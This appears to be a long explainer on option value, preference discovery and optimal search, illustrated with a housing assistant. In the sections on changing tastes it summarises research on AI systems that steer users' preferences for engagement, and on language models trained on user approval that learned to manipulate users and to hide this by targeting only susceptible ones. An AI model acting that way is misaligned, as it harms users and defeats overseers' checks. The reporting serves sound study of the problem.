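- Dixit–Pindyck option value = max(*V*<sub>now</sub>, *V*<sub>learn</sub>) − max(*V*<sub>now</sub>, *V*<sub>never</sub>)

Quasi-option value is how much learning adds for someone who will wait. The Dixit–Pindyck value is how much someone who will learn gains from being able to wait, after subtracting everything they lose by waiting. It is zero if they would do better not to wait. Here are both values for a user whose taste has an even chance of becoming clear (*q* = 0.5), with two different losses from waiting.

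| | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in the centre now | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Wait, expecting to learn | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| Wait, expecting no news | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Give up the centre and take the suburb later | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Quasi-option value | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Simple option value | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Net present value of signing | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Dixit–Pindyck option value | 0.6 | 0 |

The quasi-option value is 1.2 in both columns, yet the user should wait in the first and sign in the second. Traeger proves that committing now is strictly better exactly when its net present value exceeds the sum of the quasi-option and simple option values. The net present value is below that sum in the first column (1.8 against 2.4) and above it in the second (2.7). The Dixit–Pindyck value gives a simpler test, since the user should wait if it is positive and decide by the net present value if it is zero.

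The two measures are equal when the commitment is worth nothing on average, now or later. Traeger's example is an investment that costs 1 and pays either 2 or nothing with equal probability. Without discounting, both measures are 0.5, because an investor who waits invests only in the good case. If the good payoff rises to 4, the quasi-option value stays at 0.5, but waiting also postpones a project worth 1 on average. With a discount factor of β (what a unit received next period is worth today), the investor should wait only if β is above two thirds.

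Some of the confusion comes from labels. The OECD guide defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two immediate commitments, which gives 0.6 in the first column of the table. Traeger calls the same quantity the Dixit–Pindyck value. It already includes the cost of waiting, so subtracting *k* from it would count that cost twice.

### The rule for waiting

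The housing user with a binding lease should wait if *k* is below 2.4*q*. Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, stated the general rule that an investor should commit when the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will soon prove to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the housing example, the probability is 0.4*q* and the size is 6, which gives 2.4*q*.

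Under his rule, only bad news makes waiting worthwhile. Suppose the centre turns out to have a wonderful market, which makes a home there worth 14 instead of 10 to a user who likes the area. Signing and waiting both gain by the same amount, so the limit on *k* stays at 2.4*q*. But if living in the centre is worth only 2 instead of 4 to a user who dislikes it, the limit rises to 0.4*q* × 8 = 3.2*q*. The decision therefore depends much more on how bad the wrong home would be than on how good the right one would be.

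The rule also applies to waits of several months. If each month costs 0.6 and has a 0.5 chance of revealing the user's taste, waiting one month and then deciding is worth 8.2. Waiting as long as it takes is worth 10 − 0.6/0.5 = 8.8, since the wait lasts two months on average. In practice *q* is likely to fall, because someone who has learned nothing in three months may well learn nothing in the fourth. The assistant should sign once 2.4*q* for the next month drops below that month's cost. Dong and colleagues give a rule for questions that has the same structure. If the user knows their taste but hasn't stated it, a question reveals in a minute what another month of waiting would.

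McDonald and Siegel studied an investor who can wait indefinitely while the value of a project drifts up and down like a share price. With no upward or downward trend, the investor should wait until the project is worth *n*/(*n* − 1) times its cost, where *n* is the solution above 1 to

½σ²*n*(*n* − 1) = *r*

Here *r* is the interest rate and σ² is the variance of the project's annual growth. If both are 0.02, *n* is 2, and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. This figure does not carry over to a person's tastes. The value of McDonald and Siegel's project keeps changing unpredictably, so waiting always brings new information, whereas a user who has learned that they like the centre has little more to gain from waiting.

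There is little empirical evidence on the size of option values. The OECD guide describes a survey of 158 people about cleaner water at Clear Lake, in Iowa, which valued the chance to learn more for a year before committing at over 75% of what respondents would pay for the whole improvement. The sample was small and the payments were hypothetical. Another study in the guide, on forests in Costa Rica, found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. The same could easily be true of an assistant's estimates. If a home in the wrong area is worth 7 to the user rather than 4, the case for waiting halves, however carefully the assistant has estimated *q*.

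### Signing with an exit clause

*Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1996) shows that a firm's option to expand later generally weakens its incentive to invest now, while its option to disinvest strengthens it. Likewise, a user has less reason to commit now if they can do it later, and more reason if they can back out. An assistant can often negotiate an exit clause, so it should compare waiting with a commitment the user can leave, such as a lease with that clause.

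If the exit fee is 3 and the user is sure to learn their taste, signing in the centre yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8. A binding lease yields 7.6, so the user should be willing to give up as much as 1.2 elsewhere, such as in higher rent, to get the exit clause. As with the earlier fee of 2, the clause beats waiting when *k* is above 0.4*f*, which is now 1.2.

The clause compares better with waiting when the user might not learn their taste. Suppose waiting costs 1 and exit costs 3. If the user is sure to learn their taste, waiting is slightly better, at 9.0 against 8.8. If they have only an even chance of learning it, waiting falls to 7.8 and the clause only to 8.2, because the user pays the cost of waiting even if they learn nothing. The clause is also worth 8.2 to a tenant who is sure to notice if the centre is wrong for them but has only an even chance of acting on it.

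A revisable choice can be the best one even if the user would not pick it if it were final. *Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 2013) gives the example of a host who must choose where to hold a party before knowing the weather. A party outdoors is worth $100 in sunshine and nothing in rain. Indoors is worth $40 in sunshine and $50 in rain, and the porch is worth $90 in sunshine and $20 in rain. With a 0.7 chance of sun, outdoors is the best fixed choice, at $70. Now suppose a host who provisionally chooses the porch can buy a forecast for $1 that is right 90% of the time, then move the tables for $5. That plan is worth about $73. If moving the tables cost $10, the plan would be worth about $69, and the host should commit to outdoors. Chávez and Shachter stress that being able to revise is an advantage only if the result is better than the alternatives after all the costs of revising.

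Suppose the housing user can rent from a suburban landlord who allows tenants to leave early, while every central landlord insists on a full year. If the user is sure to learn their taste and the exit cost is 3, the suburban lease is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2, more than the 7.6 from the central lease. The assistant should then sign the suburban lease, even though the user will probably prefer the centre. At an exit cost of 5, the suburban lease is worth only 7.0, so the central lease is better.

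### How the value of flexibility depends on information

In *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, Jones and Ostroy (1984) related the value of flexibility to how much information a person expects to receive, and used this to explain why people hold cash and delay irreversible investments. In the housing example, each 0.1 increase in *q* adds 0.24 to the most the user should give up to wait.

The line is straight because we assumed that the user either learns their taste completely or learns nothing. Usually they form an impression that is right with some probability *r*. Like the hunch discussed earlier, it is worth following only if *r* is above 0.6. An impression with *r* = 0.55 carries some information but is worth nothing, because it is too weak to change the decision. At *r* = 0.8 it is worth 1.2. So a weekend visit may have no value even if a month's stay would have a lot.

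More information does not always favour the more flexible choice, either. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions need modifying when commitment is a matter of degree, as with a lease that can run for any number of months. Salanié and Treich, in *Option Value and Flexibility*, prove that the effect of better future information is ambiguous in general, and identify all the models that give a clear answer, including the classic ones. An assistant can therefore assume that better information favours flexibility in an all-or-nothing choice like the housing example, but not when it has to choose the length of a lease or the size of a deposit.

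Information can also come from reflection. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that pausing to clarify one's own values has positive expected utility under broad conditions. Someone who rates "a flat in the centre" at 7.6 may not yet have distinguished a flat above a bar from one on a quiet courtyard. If thinking it over leads them to rate the two at 6.2 and 9, they can ask for the courtyard. The proof assumes that people's current valuation equals the average of the valuations they expect to hold after reflecting, and that they think the finer options might differ in value. It excludes experiences that transform what a person wants.

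### Why waiting may not pay

The flats in the centre may all be taken while the user waits. If the probability of this is *h*, waiting is worth 2.4 − 3.6*h* to a user who is sure to learn their taste. A one-in-four chance of losing the centre lowers that value from 2.4 to 1.5, and above two in three it is negative, so the user should commit now. McDonald and Siegel found that the risk of an opportunity vanishing has the same effect as a higher interest rate. In their formula, a 4% annual risk raises *r* from 0.02 to 0.06, and the investor should then commit when the project is worth 1.5 times its cost instead of twice.

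An assistant often faces several decisions with different deadlines, so it can wait on some and not on others. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) models problems in which information improves as opportunities expire. It compares the gain from choosing a lasting option after the next piece of news with the loss from carrying it out later. If the gain is at least as large as the loss, the agent can limit its current choice to taking an expiring option or moving on. If a monthly room in the centre is available only until Friday and both leases will still be on offer in spring, the assistant should decide about the room now and wait on the leases.

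Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated stock ordering, where a cheap supplier closes before the demand forecast improves and a more expensive one stays open. They then added a surcharge for ordering late from the more expensive supplier. When the surcharge exceeded about 0.54 per unit, it was sometimes best to order from that supplier early. At a surcharge of 1, a learning program that always deferred these orders still outperformed one that could place any order at any time, apparently because it had fewer choices to learn about. At higher surcharges, its advantage disappeared. Always deferring can therefore be a useful shortcut when waiting adds little expense, but it can lead to worse decisions as that expense grows.

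Delay can also have irreversible effects. The OECD guide gives the example of climate policy, where postponing action avoids spending that governments cannot recover but allows warming that they cannot reverse. A family that waits to choose between two areas may miss the deadline for a school place in both.

An option can also expire before the user learns anything that would change their choice. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a plan with branches improves on a fixed plan only if, before the irreversible outcome, the agent observes something that changes what it should do next. An exit clause that lapses after four weeks will not help a tenant who starts to hate the commute in the third month.

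The most serious limitation for an assistant is that the user may learn nothing just by waiting. In the 1974 model, knowledge arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, for example from laboratory research on its plants. Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 note calls this independent learning and contrasts it with dependent learning, where only development produces the information, as when an oil company has to drill to find out what lies under the seabed. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. How much depends on how quickly the information comes, and one exploratory well may be enough.

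Many tastes in housing are like this. For the user in the airport hotel, *q* is zero, and waiting is worth 7.6 − *k* however long it lasts. If living in the centre is certain to reveal their taste, signing a lease there with an exit cost of 3 is worth 8.8. Under a binding lease they would learn just as much but could not act on it, so the lease would still be worth 7.6.

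## Discovered, constructed and changed preferences

A trial rental in the city centre can reveal a user's taste only if the user already has one. Suppose someone rents there for three months and then wants to stay. They may have discovered a preference they already had, formed one while living there, or switched from preferring the suburb to preferring the centre. They would tell the assistant the same thing in each case, but they would need different kinds of help.

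The economist Charles Plott gave the first account its usual name, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have stable and consistent preferences but come to understand them only through "a process of reflection and practice". Their early choices contain errors, which experience removes. People with the same taste should therefore end up making the same choices, wherever they started.

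The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic doubted that people always have such a ranking to discover, as did James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne, who studied how consumers choose. In their view, people often construct a preference when a task requires one, using whatever method the task suggests. The starting point can then have a lasting effect on what they prefer.

On the third account, the person had a real preference and now has a different one. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler found that people fail to predict such changes in their own tastes (cited in Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019, *Preference Discovery*).

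The accounts also imply different values for flexibility. If a tenant in the wrong area has a chance *a* of growing to like it as much as the other area, the expected loss from a binding lease in the centre falls from 2.4 to 2.4(1 − *a*). An assistant that expected everyone to adapt would see no reason to pay for an exit clause. It is harder to decide whether the assistant may count adaptation as success.

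### Arbitrary numbers, consistent answers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported the best-known evidence that people construct their preferences. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine and a cordless keyboard. For each, the students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random device decided which answer counted, so the students had a reason to answer carefully. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. An arbitrary number thus affected how much the students would pay, but their answers were consistent with each other, as over 95% valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

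The students might have been unsure how good the keyboard was, so in the next experiment 132 people priced something they had just experienced, an unpleasant high-pitched noise. Some first considered whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, others for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, they then stated the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of it. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the gap between them did not close.

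In a further experiment, 44 students heard three different noises, each with its own suggested payment. Half of the students got suggestions of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the others got the same amounts in reverse order. For the third noise, students who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, even though they had just considered 90, while those who had started at 90 asked for 63. The first suggestion had more effect than the latest one. An assistant that opens with "Would you pay 1,800 a month?" may affect every figure the user gives afterwards.

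Ninety students priced longer noises after considering an amount taken from their social security number. Those with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average, against $3.55 for those with low ones, but the number made no significant difference to how students ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. The housing assistant should therefore trust a comparison such as "I'd take the balcony over the second bedroom" more than a price such as "A balcony is worth 150 a month to me."

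Later tests found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure with ordinary goods in 2012 and found very little anchoring. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, paid 200 students to drink a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a soft drink, after suggesting amounts of £0.05, £0.25 or £1.25. The suggestions had no significant effect. Tufano thought this might be because these students answered yes or no to thirty prices, whereas the students in the earlier study had to produce a figure themselves. If so, how an assistant asks matters at least as much as the first number it mentions.

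### What repeated markets teach

Markets in which odd behaviour fades with practice support Plott's hypothesis. People usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, a pattern known as the endowment effect. List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, studied traders in two real marketplaces and found that the effect shrank as they gained experience.

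Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, distinguish value learning, in which people find out their own tastes, from institutional learning, in which they find out how a market or procedure works. A trader may part with a card more readily because they now know how much they like it, or because they have become used to trading. *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* similarly distinguishes uncertainty about what to choose from uncertainty about trading, and conjectures that the latter matters more.

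An experiment with lotteries fits that conjecture. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) had 175 students buy and sell two bets in six-round auctions. One bet gave a 19% chance of £18 and the other an 81% chance of £4. The students saw the market price after every round, but nobody played a bet until the end, so they practised trading without experiencing what they traded. By the sixth round, the difference between buying and selling prices in the market was no longer statistically significant.

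A second inconsistency, which Slovic and Lichtenstein first reported in 1968, persisted. Many people choose the safer bet when they have to pick one but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first round of selling, 59 of the 175 students gave prices that contradicted their choice in one direction or the other, and 61 did in the sixth. Loomes and colleagues point out that a market corrects only mistakes that cost something. Someone who bids too much and still loses the auction pays nothing, so they have no reason to change.

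Tufano's students did experience what they were pricing, since anyone who sold had to drink 60 ml on the spot. Although the groups were formed at random, their average prices drifted apart. Differences between groups accounted for 17% of the variation in prices in the first round and 57% in the sixth. If the students had been discovering private tastes, the averages should have stayed roughly equal. The students had apparently taken the going price as a guide to their own feelings about vinegar. A remark such as "most people in your position pay about 1,400" could have the same effect on a tenant.

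An assistant learns little from seeing a user's answers settle. The user may have discovered a taste, copied a market price, stayed loyal to their own first answer or learned to use the search filters. As Delaney and colleagues note, choices also look stable when a person has simply stopped trying new things. A better check is to change which options the user sees first. The assistant can show the suburban flats first a week later, or vary the order across many users. If preferences change with the order, the order is helping to shape them.

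### Finding a taste that already exists

If the user's taste is fixed but unknown, the assistant should help them estimate it accurately. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, show that this depends on which experiences come together. In their model, a bundle *x* lists the features a person experiences at once, β gives the true value of each feature, and the person feels

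*u* = α + *x*′β + ε

where α is a known baseline and ε is random noise, such as a bad mood. The person compares *u* with what they expected and revises their estimate of β in proportion to the surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + [*Wx* / (1 + *x*′*Wx*)] × surprise

The matrix *W* records how uncertain they are about each feature and how far past experience has mixed the features up.

Suppose a user overestimates what living in the centre is worth to them by 1 point and underestimates what a quiet courtyard is worth by 3. They are equally unsure about both, and a month's experience is about as noisy as their initial guesses. The assistant books a central flat with a courtyard, which on average turns out 2 points better than they expected. The user cannot tell what made the difference, so they credit a third of it to the centre, a third to the courtyard and a third to luck, which raises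 their opinion of the centre even though it was already too high.

| Average error in the user's estimate | Centre | Courtyard |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| One month in a central flat with a courtyard | +1.67 | −2.33 |
| Two months in the same flat | +1.8 | −2.2 |
| One month in the centre without a courtyard, one in the suburb with one | +0.5 | −1.5 |

However long the user stays in the first flat, the errors only approach +2 and −2, where they cancel out. The flat is then exactly as good as the user expects, so they have no reason to revise their estimates, but they may pay too much for their next central flat. Della Lena and colleagues prove that total error is lowest when people experience each feature on its own and equally often. That minimum is σ²*n*²/*t* for *n* features and *t* experiences, where σ² is the variance of the noise.

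A designer can slow a person's learning about their own tastes without knowing anything about those tastes. The most effective way is to keep repeating the combinations the person has had most often, which resembles how recommendation systems favour popular items. Breaking up these combinations speeds learning. For example, a central flat on a quiet street would be informative for a user who has only had central flats with cafés downstairs.

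A seller may prefer the slower kind. The paper models a monopolist who knows the buyer's errors and cares mostly about later sales. This seller preserves the buyer's mistaken preference for a product whenever the apparent profit on that product exceeds the true profit on the best alternative. An assistant that earns more from central lettings would have that incentive, and could act on it while showing only real flats and describing them accurately.

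The model also weakens one argument that preferences are constructed, because a rational learner with a fixed taste can give shifting and seemingly inconsistent valuations if the features have always come in bundles. But the model does not explain why a social security number should affect how much someone would pay for a keyboard, since the number gives them no experience of the keyboard.

### Helping a taste to form

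When a user has no prior taste, the assistant has nothing to estimate, and the user's satisfaction with the outcome is weak evidence that the process went well. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a sequel by Ariely and colleagues, argues that this matters for economics, because a voluntary purchase need not leave people better off if they don't reliably know what they like.

The assistant can still avoid letting accidents, such as the order of viewings, determine the result. It can show both areas before it asks for a preference, since the first stated answer tends to stick. It can ask for comparisons before prices, and go through the options in the opposite order before the user signs. It can also tell the user how the preference came about. Someone who hears "You saw six central flats before you saw any in the suburb" and still wants the centre has more reason to call that preference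 their own than someone who never knew.

The case for waiting also changes when preferences are constructed. A user who has formed a preference after a fair look at both areas has no hidden fact left to uncover. If they could have become equally happy in either, the assistant can sign. Further delay would mainly add rent and leave more time for something irrelevant to change the preference.

### Choosing for a self that will change

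Now take a user who knows they prefer the centre. Each half-year there is worth 10 to them, and each half-year in the suburb is worth 4. The assistant predicts from the records of similar tenants that six months in the suburb would change this user's taste, so that a half-year in the suburb would then be worth 12 to them and one in the centre 4. If they live in the centre, their taste will stay the same. More information about the user's present taste will not settle where they should live.

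Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that a person should choose the option with the highest weighted average of their past, present and future selves' utilities. If we leave out the past self and give the present taste a weight of *w*, a later half-year in the suburb scores 4*w* + 12(1 − *w*), while one in the centre scores 10 whatever the weight. The suburb therefore scores higher if *w* is below a quarter.

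The average becomes a problem when someone else can influence the future self. If the assistant could make the user so fond of the suburb that a half-year there was worth 20, the suburb would win at any *w* below 0.625. An assistant that maximizes the average therefore has an incentive to make the user easier to please, unless the weights also depend on how the future self came about.

Pettigrew's method needs a value for each outcome, and the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people sometimes cannot supply one. Nobody knows what being a parent is like for them until they are one, and parenthood also changes what they care about. Paul suggests that someone facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Pettigrew replied that people can treat the unknown value as another uncertainty and estimate it from how the choice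 turned out for others like them. An assistant with thousands of tenants' records is well placed to make that estimate. Paul worries that people who decide by such statistics are no longer choosing from their own point of view. Moving to a suburb is rarely as drastic as having a child, so Pettigrew's reply is stronger here, but it only helps the assistant predict an outcome, not decide whether to bring it about.

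### When the assistant can change the taste it serves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally model this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model of sequential decisions has states of the world, actions, and one reward function that scores what happens. Theirs adds a set of cognitive states θ, each with its own reward function that may score the same event differently, and lets the AI's actions move the person from one θ to another. They call a situation normatively ambiguous when no plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

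In one example, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. A system that maximizes the sum of these scores will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on long-run engagement come close to this objective.

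Judging everything by the person's initial preferences has its own problems. If Bob already believes the conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will try to keep him believing them, even if he begins to doubt them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him while he is miserable.

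The paper compares eight objectives, including a person's final judgement of everything that happened and the tastes they would have had without the AI. In some of the examples, each objective either encourages influence the person may not want or makes the AI so cautious that it does nothing. Shortening the planning horizon helps only partly, because it rules out slow manipulation but favours clickbait, whose harms come later.

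In a follow-up, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the users. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and behave properly with everyone else, which makes the problem hard to catch by checking average conversations.

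### Where helping becomes steering

The user who would come to love the suburb is a hard case because nobody need lie to them and they would later be glad. Over three years, or six half-years, the choice depends on whose verdict the assistant adds up:

| Taste that scores the three years | Centre | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| The user's taste today | 60 | 24 |
| The user's taste at each moment | 60 | 64 |
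| The user's taste at the end | 60 | 72 |

If each moment is scored by the person's taste at that moment, the suburb scores higher over three years but lower over eighteen months, by 28 to 30. It would be odd if the right to change someone's taste depended on how long they stayed. Later approval is no better as a test, because successful manipulation also produces it.

An assistant should certainly be honest, and honesty is a more natural line to draw, but an assistant can still push a user in one direction by selecting which true things to show. The sunny photographs and the flat with the courtyard in the earlier example could all have been genuine.

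Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. They propose allowing a plan only if it scores at least as high as inaction by every taste the person might come to have, a condition they call unambiguous desirability. If the user would have rented in the centre anyway, this rules out the suburb, which scores 24 by their current taste, against 60 for the centre. But if they would otherwise have taken a cousin's spare room in the suburb, the assistant is not allowed to help them rent the central flat they asked for, because the centre scores far lower by a taste they don't yet have but would have acquired at the cousin's.

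The assistant could also count what a trial teaches users about their existing tastes as a benefit, but not any change in those tastes. This works well on the earlier cases, since the sunny photographs don't count but trials in both areas for an undecided user still do. In the hard case, half a year in the suburb teaches the user nothing about their present taste and leaves them 6 worse off, so the assistant would book the centre.

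That line is too strict for people who want to change. Someone may ask for help learning to enjoy a quieter life, and as Carroll and colleagues note, changing people is often the whole purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Their model has no direct way to express a preference about one's own preferences, and they suggest adding one. They also show that the same utilities can describe welcome or objectionable influence, depending on the situation they represent, so an assistant may be unable to tell which it is from utilities alone.

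The assistant can, however, ask users whether they would welcome a change in their preferences. In the hard case, it could book the centre by default and mention once that most similar tenants who tried the suburb came to prefer it. A suburban trial would help a user who replies that they would like that to happen to them, but it would steer one who says they would hate to become that person. Such consent is imperfect, since the wording of the forecast can sway the answer and the user may be unable to imagine the life they are agreeing to. But the user gives it before the assistant has altered the taste they use to judge the plan.

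The assistant needs to ask before the trial because an exit clause will not correct the mistake afterwards. Although a tenant who discovers that they dislike the suburb can pay the fee and leave, one whose taste has changed will not want to leave, even if leaving is free.

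## Learning by trying, and when to stop

Now suppose that living in the suburb would reveal the user's taste without changing it. The user can't discover that taste by waiting in an airport hotel, so they have to spend time in the suburb. Even if the assistant finds a free room there, the user gives up weeks they could have spent somewhere they already know they like. They need a way to decide which places to try and when to stop and settle.

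### The reservation value of an untried option

Suppose a user has a flat in the centre that they know is worth 7 to them. The suburb is worth 10 with probability 0.4 and 4 otherwise, and a trial would reveal which. Rent and lost comfort would reduce the value of the trial by 1, and the user could keep the flat in the meantime. The suburb is worth 6.4 on average, so without a trial they would stay put. After a trial they would move only if it went well, so trying is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 − 1 = 7.2. This is more than 7, so they should try the suburb. If the flat were worth 8, trying would be worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 − 1 = 7.8, so they should keep the flat without a trial.

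The answer changes at a point called the reservation value. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, defines it for a searcher, Pandora, who faces a row of closed boxes. Opening a box costs *c* and shows her the reward *x* inside. When she stops, she keeps the best reward she has found. If delay costs her nothing, the reservation value *z* of a box solves

*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)]

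The right-hand side is the expected amount by which the reward exceeds *z*, counted as zero when the reward is below *z*. For the suburb, 1 = 0.4 × (10 − *z*), so *z* = 7.5. A user whose flat was worth exactly 7.5 would be indifferent between trying the suburb and staying.

Weitzman proved that Pandora should next open the closed box with the highest *z*, and stop once her best reward so far exceeds the *z* of every box still closed. Each *z* depends only on its own box, so an assistant could calculate it for one area at a time.

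The resulting order can be surprising. Suppose the user with a flat worth 7 could also try the coast, which is worth 14 with probability 0.2 and 2 otherwise. As before, trying it subtracts 1 from the value the user ends up with.

| | Suburb | Coast |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Reservation value | 7.5 | 9 |
| Value of trying it first, then the other if need be | 7.44 | 7.56 |

The user should try the coast first, although it is worse on average and they are more likely to end up in the suburb (a probability of 0.32, compared with 0.2 for the coast). If they tried the suburb first and liked it, they would settle for 10 and never learn whether the coast was worth 14.

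The coast's reservation value doesn't depend on the 2. A user who disliked the coast would go back to the flat whether the coast was worth 2 to them or 6. Only good news counts in a trial, because the user can leave. This reverses Bernanke's rule for waiting, in which only bad news counts because a lease can trap the tenant in a bad home. However, if the trial month itself would be miserable, *c* should include that.

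Delay makes trials less attractive. Let β be what a reward after the trial is worth relative to the same reward now. For a user who cannot enjoy any home until the search is over, Weitzman's full equation is

*c* = β E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)] − (1 − β)*z*

With β = 0.95, the suburb's reservation value falls from 7.5 to about 6.5, and the user with a flat worth 7 should stay.

### When a ranking is not enough

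Weitzman warned that his rule does not generalise easily. One reason is that it assumes Pandora has time to open as many boxes as she likes. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, give an example in which she already has a reward of 10. One closed box holds 14 with probability one half, another holds 18 with probability one fifth, both are otherwise empty, and each costs 1 to open. If she can open only one more, she should choose the first, which gives an expected value of 11.0 after the opening cost, against 10.6 for the second. If she can open both, she should start with the second, which has the higher reservation value (13 against 12), because that order has an expected value of 11.4 instead of 11.3. A user with time for only one trial before a deadline should therefore compare the trials by their expected values, not their reservation values.

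Pandora can also return to any box she has opened, while a tenant who gives up a flat to try the suburb may not get it back. If the user in the first example couldn't return to the flat, the trial would be worth only 6.4 − 1 = 5.4. Trying the suburb makes sense for them only because the flat stays available, and a holding fee above 0.2 would exceed the gain.

Her boxes are also independent, whereas in the original housing example a user who dislikes the suburb is certain to like the centre, so one trial settles both questions. If that trial costs 2, the suburb's reservation value is 5, below the 7.6 that the centre is worth untried, so a user following the rule would skip the trial. Yet a user who takes it always ends up in the right area, for a net value of 10 − 2 = 8. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favour options whose rewards are highly correlated with others, but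 saw no simple rule for how much.

Finally, Pandora must open a box before she can take it, whereas a user can sign a lease without a trial. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, note that no simple ranking of the options solves this version optimally. Suppose the centre is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and 4 otherwise, a trial costs 1, and the user has another home to fall back on. The best choice then depends on two thresholds, which a single reservation value cannot represent. If the other home is worth less than 6.5, the user should sign for the centre untried, because the expected benefit of a trial is less than its cost. If it is worth between 6.5 and about 8.3, they should try the centre, and above that they should keep the other home.

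### Repeated trials and the Gittins index

Many tastes take more than one trial to learn, and the trials may themselves be enjoyable. The Gittins index extends the reservation value to these cases. Suppose an assistant orders the user's lunch every day. Each café has a state, which is what the user has learned about it so far, and each lunch from it gives some enjoyment and may change the state. Suppose also that the user could switch permanently to a daily lunch of known quality. The café's index is the quality at which the user would be indifferent between switching now and ordering from the café at least once more, with the option to switch later.

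Say a new café is worth 10 per lunch with probability 0.4 and 4 otherwise, and one lunch reveals which. Let γ be the chance, after each lunch, that there will be another. The index λ then solves

λ = (1 − γ) × 6.4 + γ × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6λ)

The first term covers the trial lunch. The second covers all later lunches, which the user will order from the new café if they liked it. If they didn't, they will have the guaranteed lunch instead. For a visitor in town for a single lunch, γ = 0 and the index is 6.4, the café's average value. With γ = 0.5, or two lunches on average, the index is about 7.4. With γ = 0.9, or ten lunches on average, it is about 9.2, so the user should try the new café even if their regular one is worth 9.

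Scully and Terenin set out the conditions under which always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal. The options must be independent, and only the chosen option may change. Either rewards must be limited in size and count for less the later they come, or every option must be certain to end and have a finite expected total reward.

Everyday choices can break these conditions. A user's appetite for curry recovers while they eat other things, so an option's value changes even when it isn't chosen. As a fixed departure date approaches, the value of learning about every café falls at the same time. The cost of moving to a new area depends on where the user lives now, so the value of one area depends on another. Scully and Terenin call the optimality result fragile, but report that index rules often perform well outside its conditions, including in searches where one result gives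 information about others.

### Tastes that only use can reveal

In Kreps's model, a person learns their taste before choosing from the menu, regardless of what they do in the meantime. In *Preference discovery and experimentation*, Cooke (2017) makes the learning depend on what the person consumes. The person chooses both something to consume today and a menu for tomorrow. By consuming today's item, they learn how much they like it and anything this implies about their other tastes.

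In Cooke's example, a commuter called Alice knows how much she likes the bus and suspects she would like Uber less. If she takes the bus today, she has no reason to keep Uber as an option for tomorrow, because she will have learned nothing new about it. If she takes Uber today, she may want to keep it as an option in case she turns out to love it. Taking Lyft could also give her a reason to keep Uber as an option, since it would tell her something about ride-sharing in general.

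The same holds for the user whose flat in the centre is worth 7. Let δ be the weight on the later period, where δ can be above 1 if that period is longer.

| | Centre only on the later menu | Both areas on the later menu |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the centre first | 7 + 7δ | 7 + 7δ |
| Live in the suburb first | 6.4 + 7δ | 6.4 + 8.2δ |

Keeping the option of the suburb open is worth 1.2δ to a user who tries it first and nothing to one who stays in the centre. The trial lowers expected enjoyment by 0.6, so it is worthwhile when δ is above 0.5.

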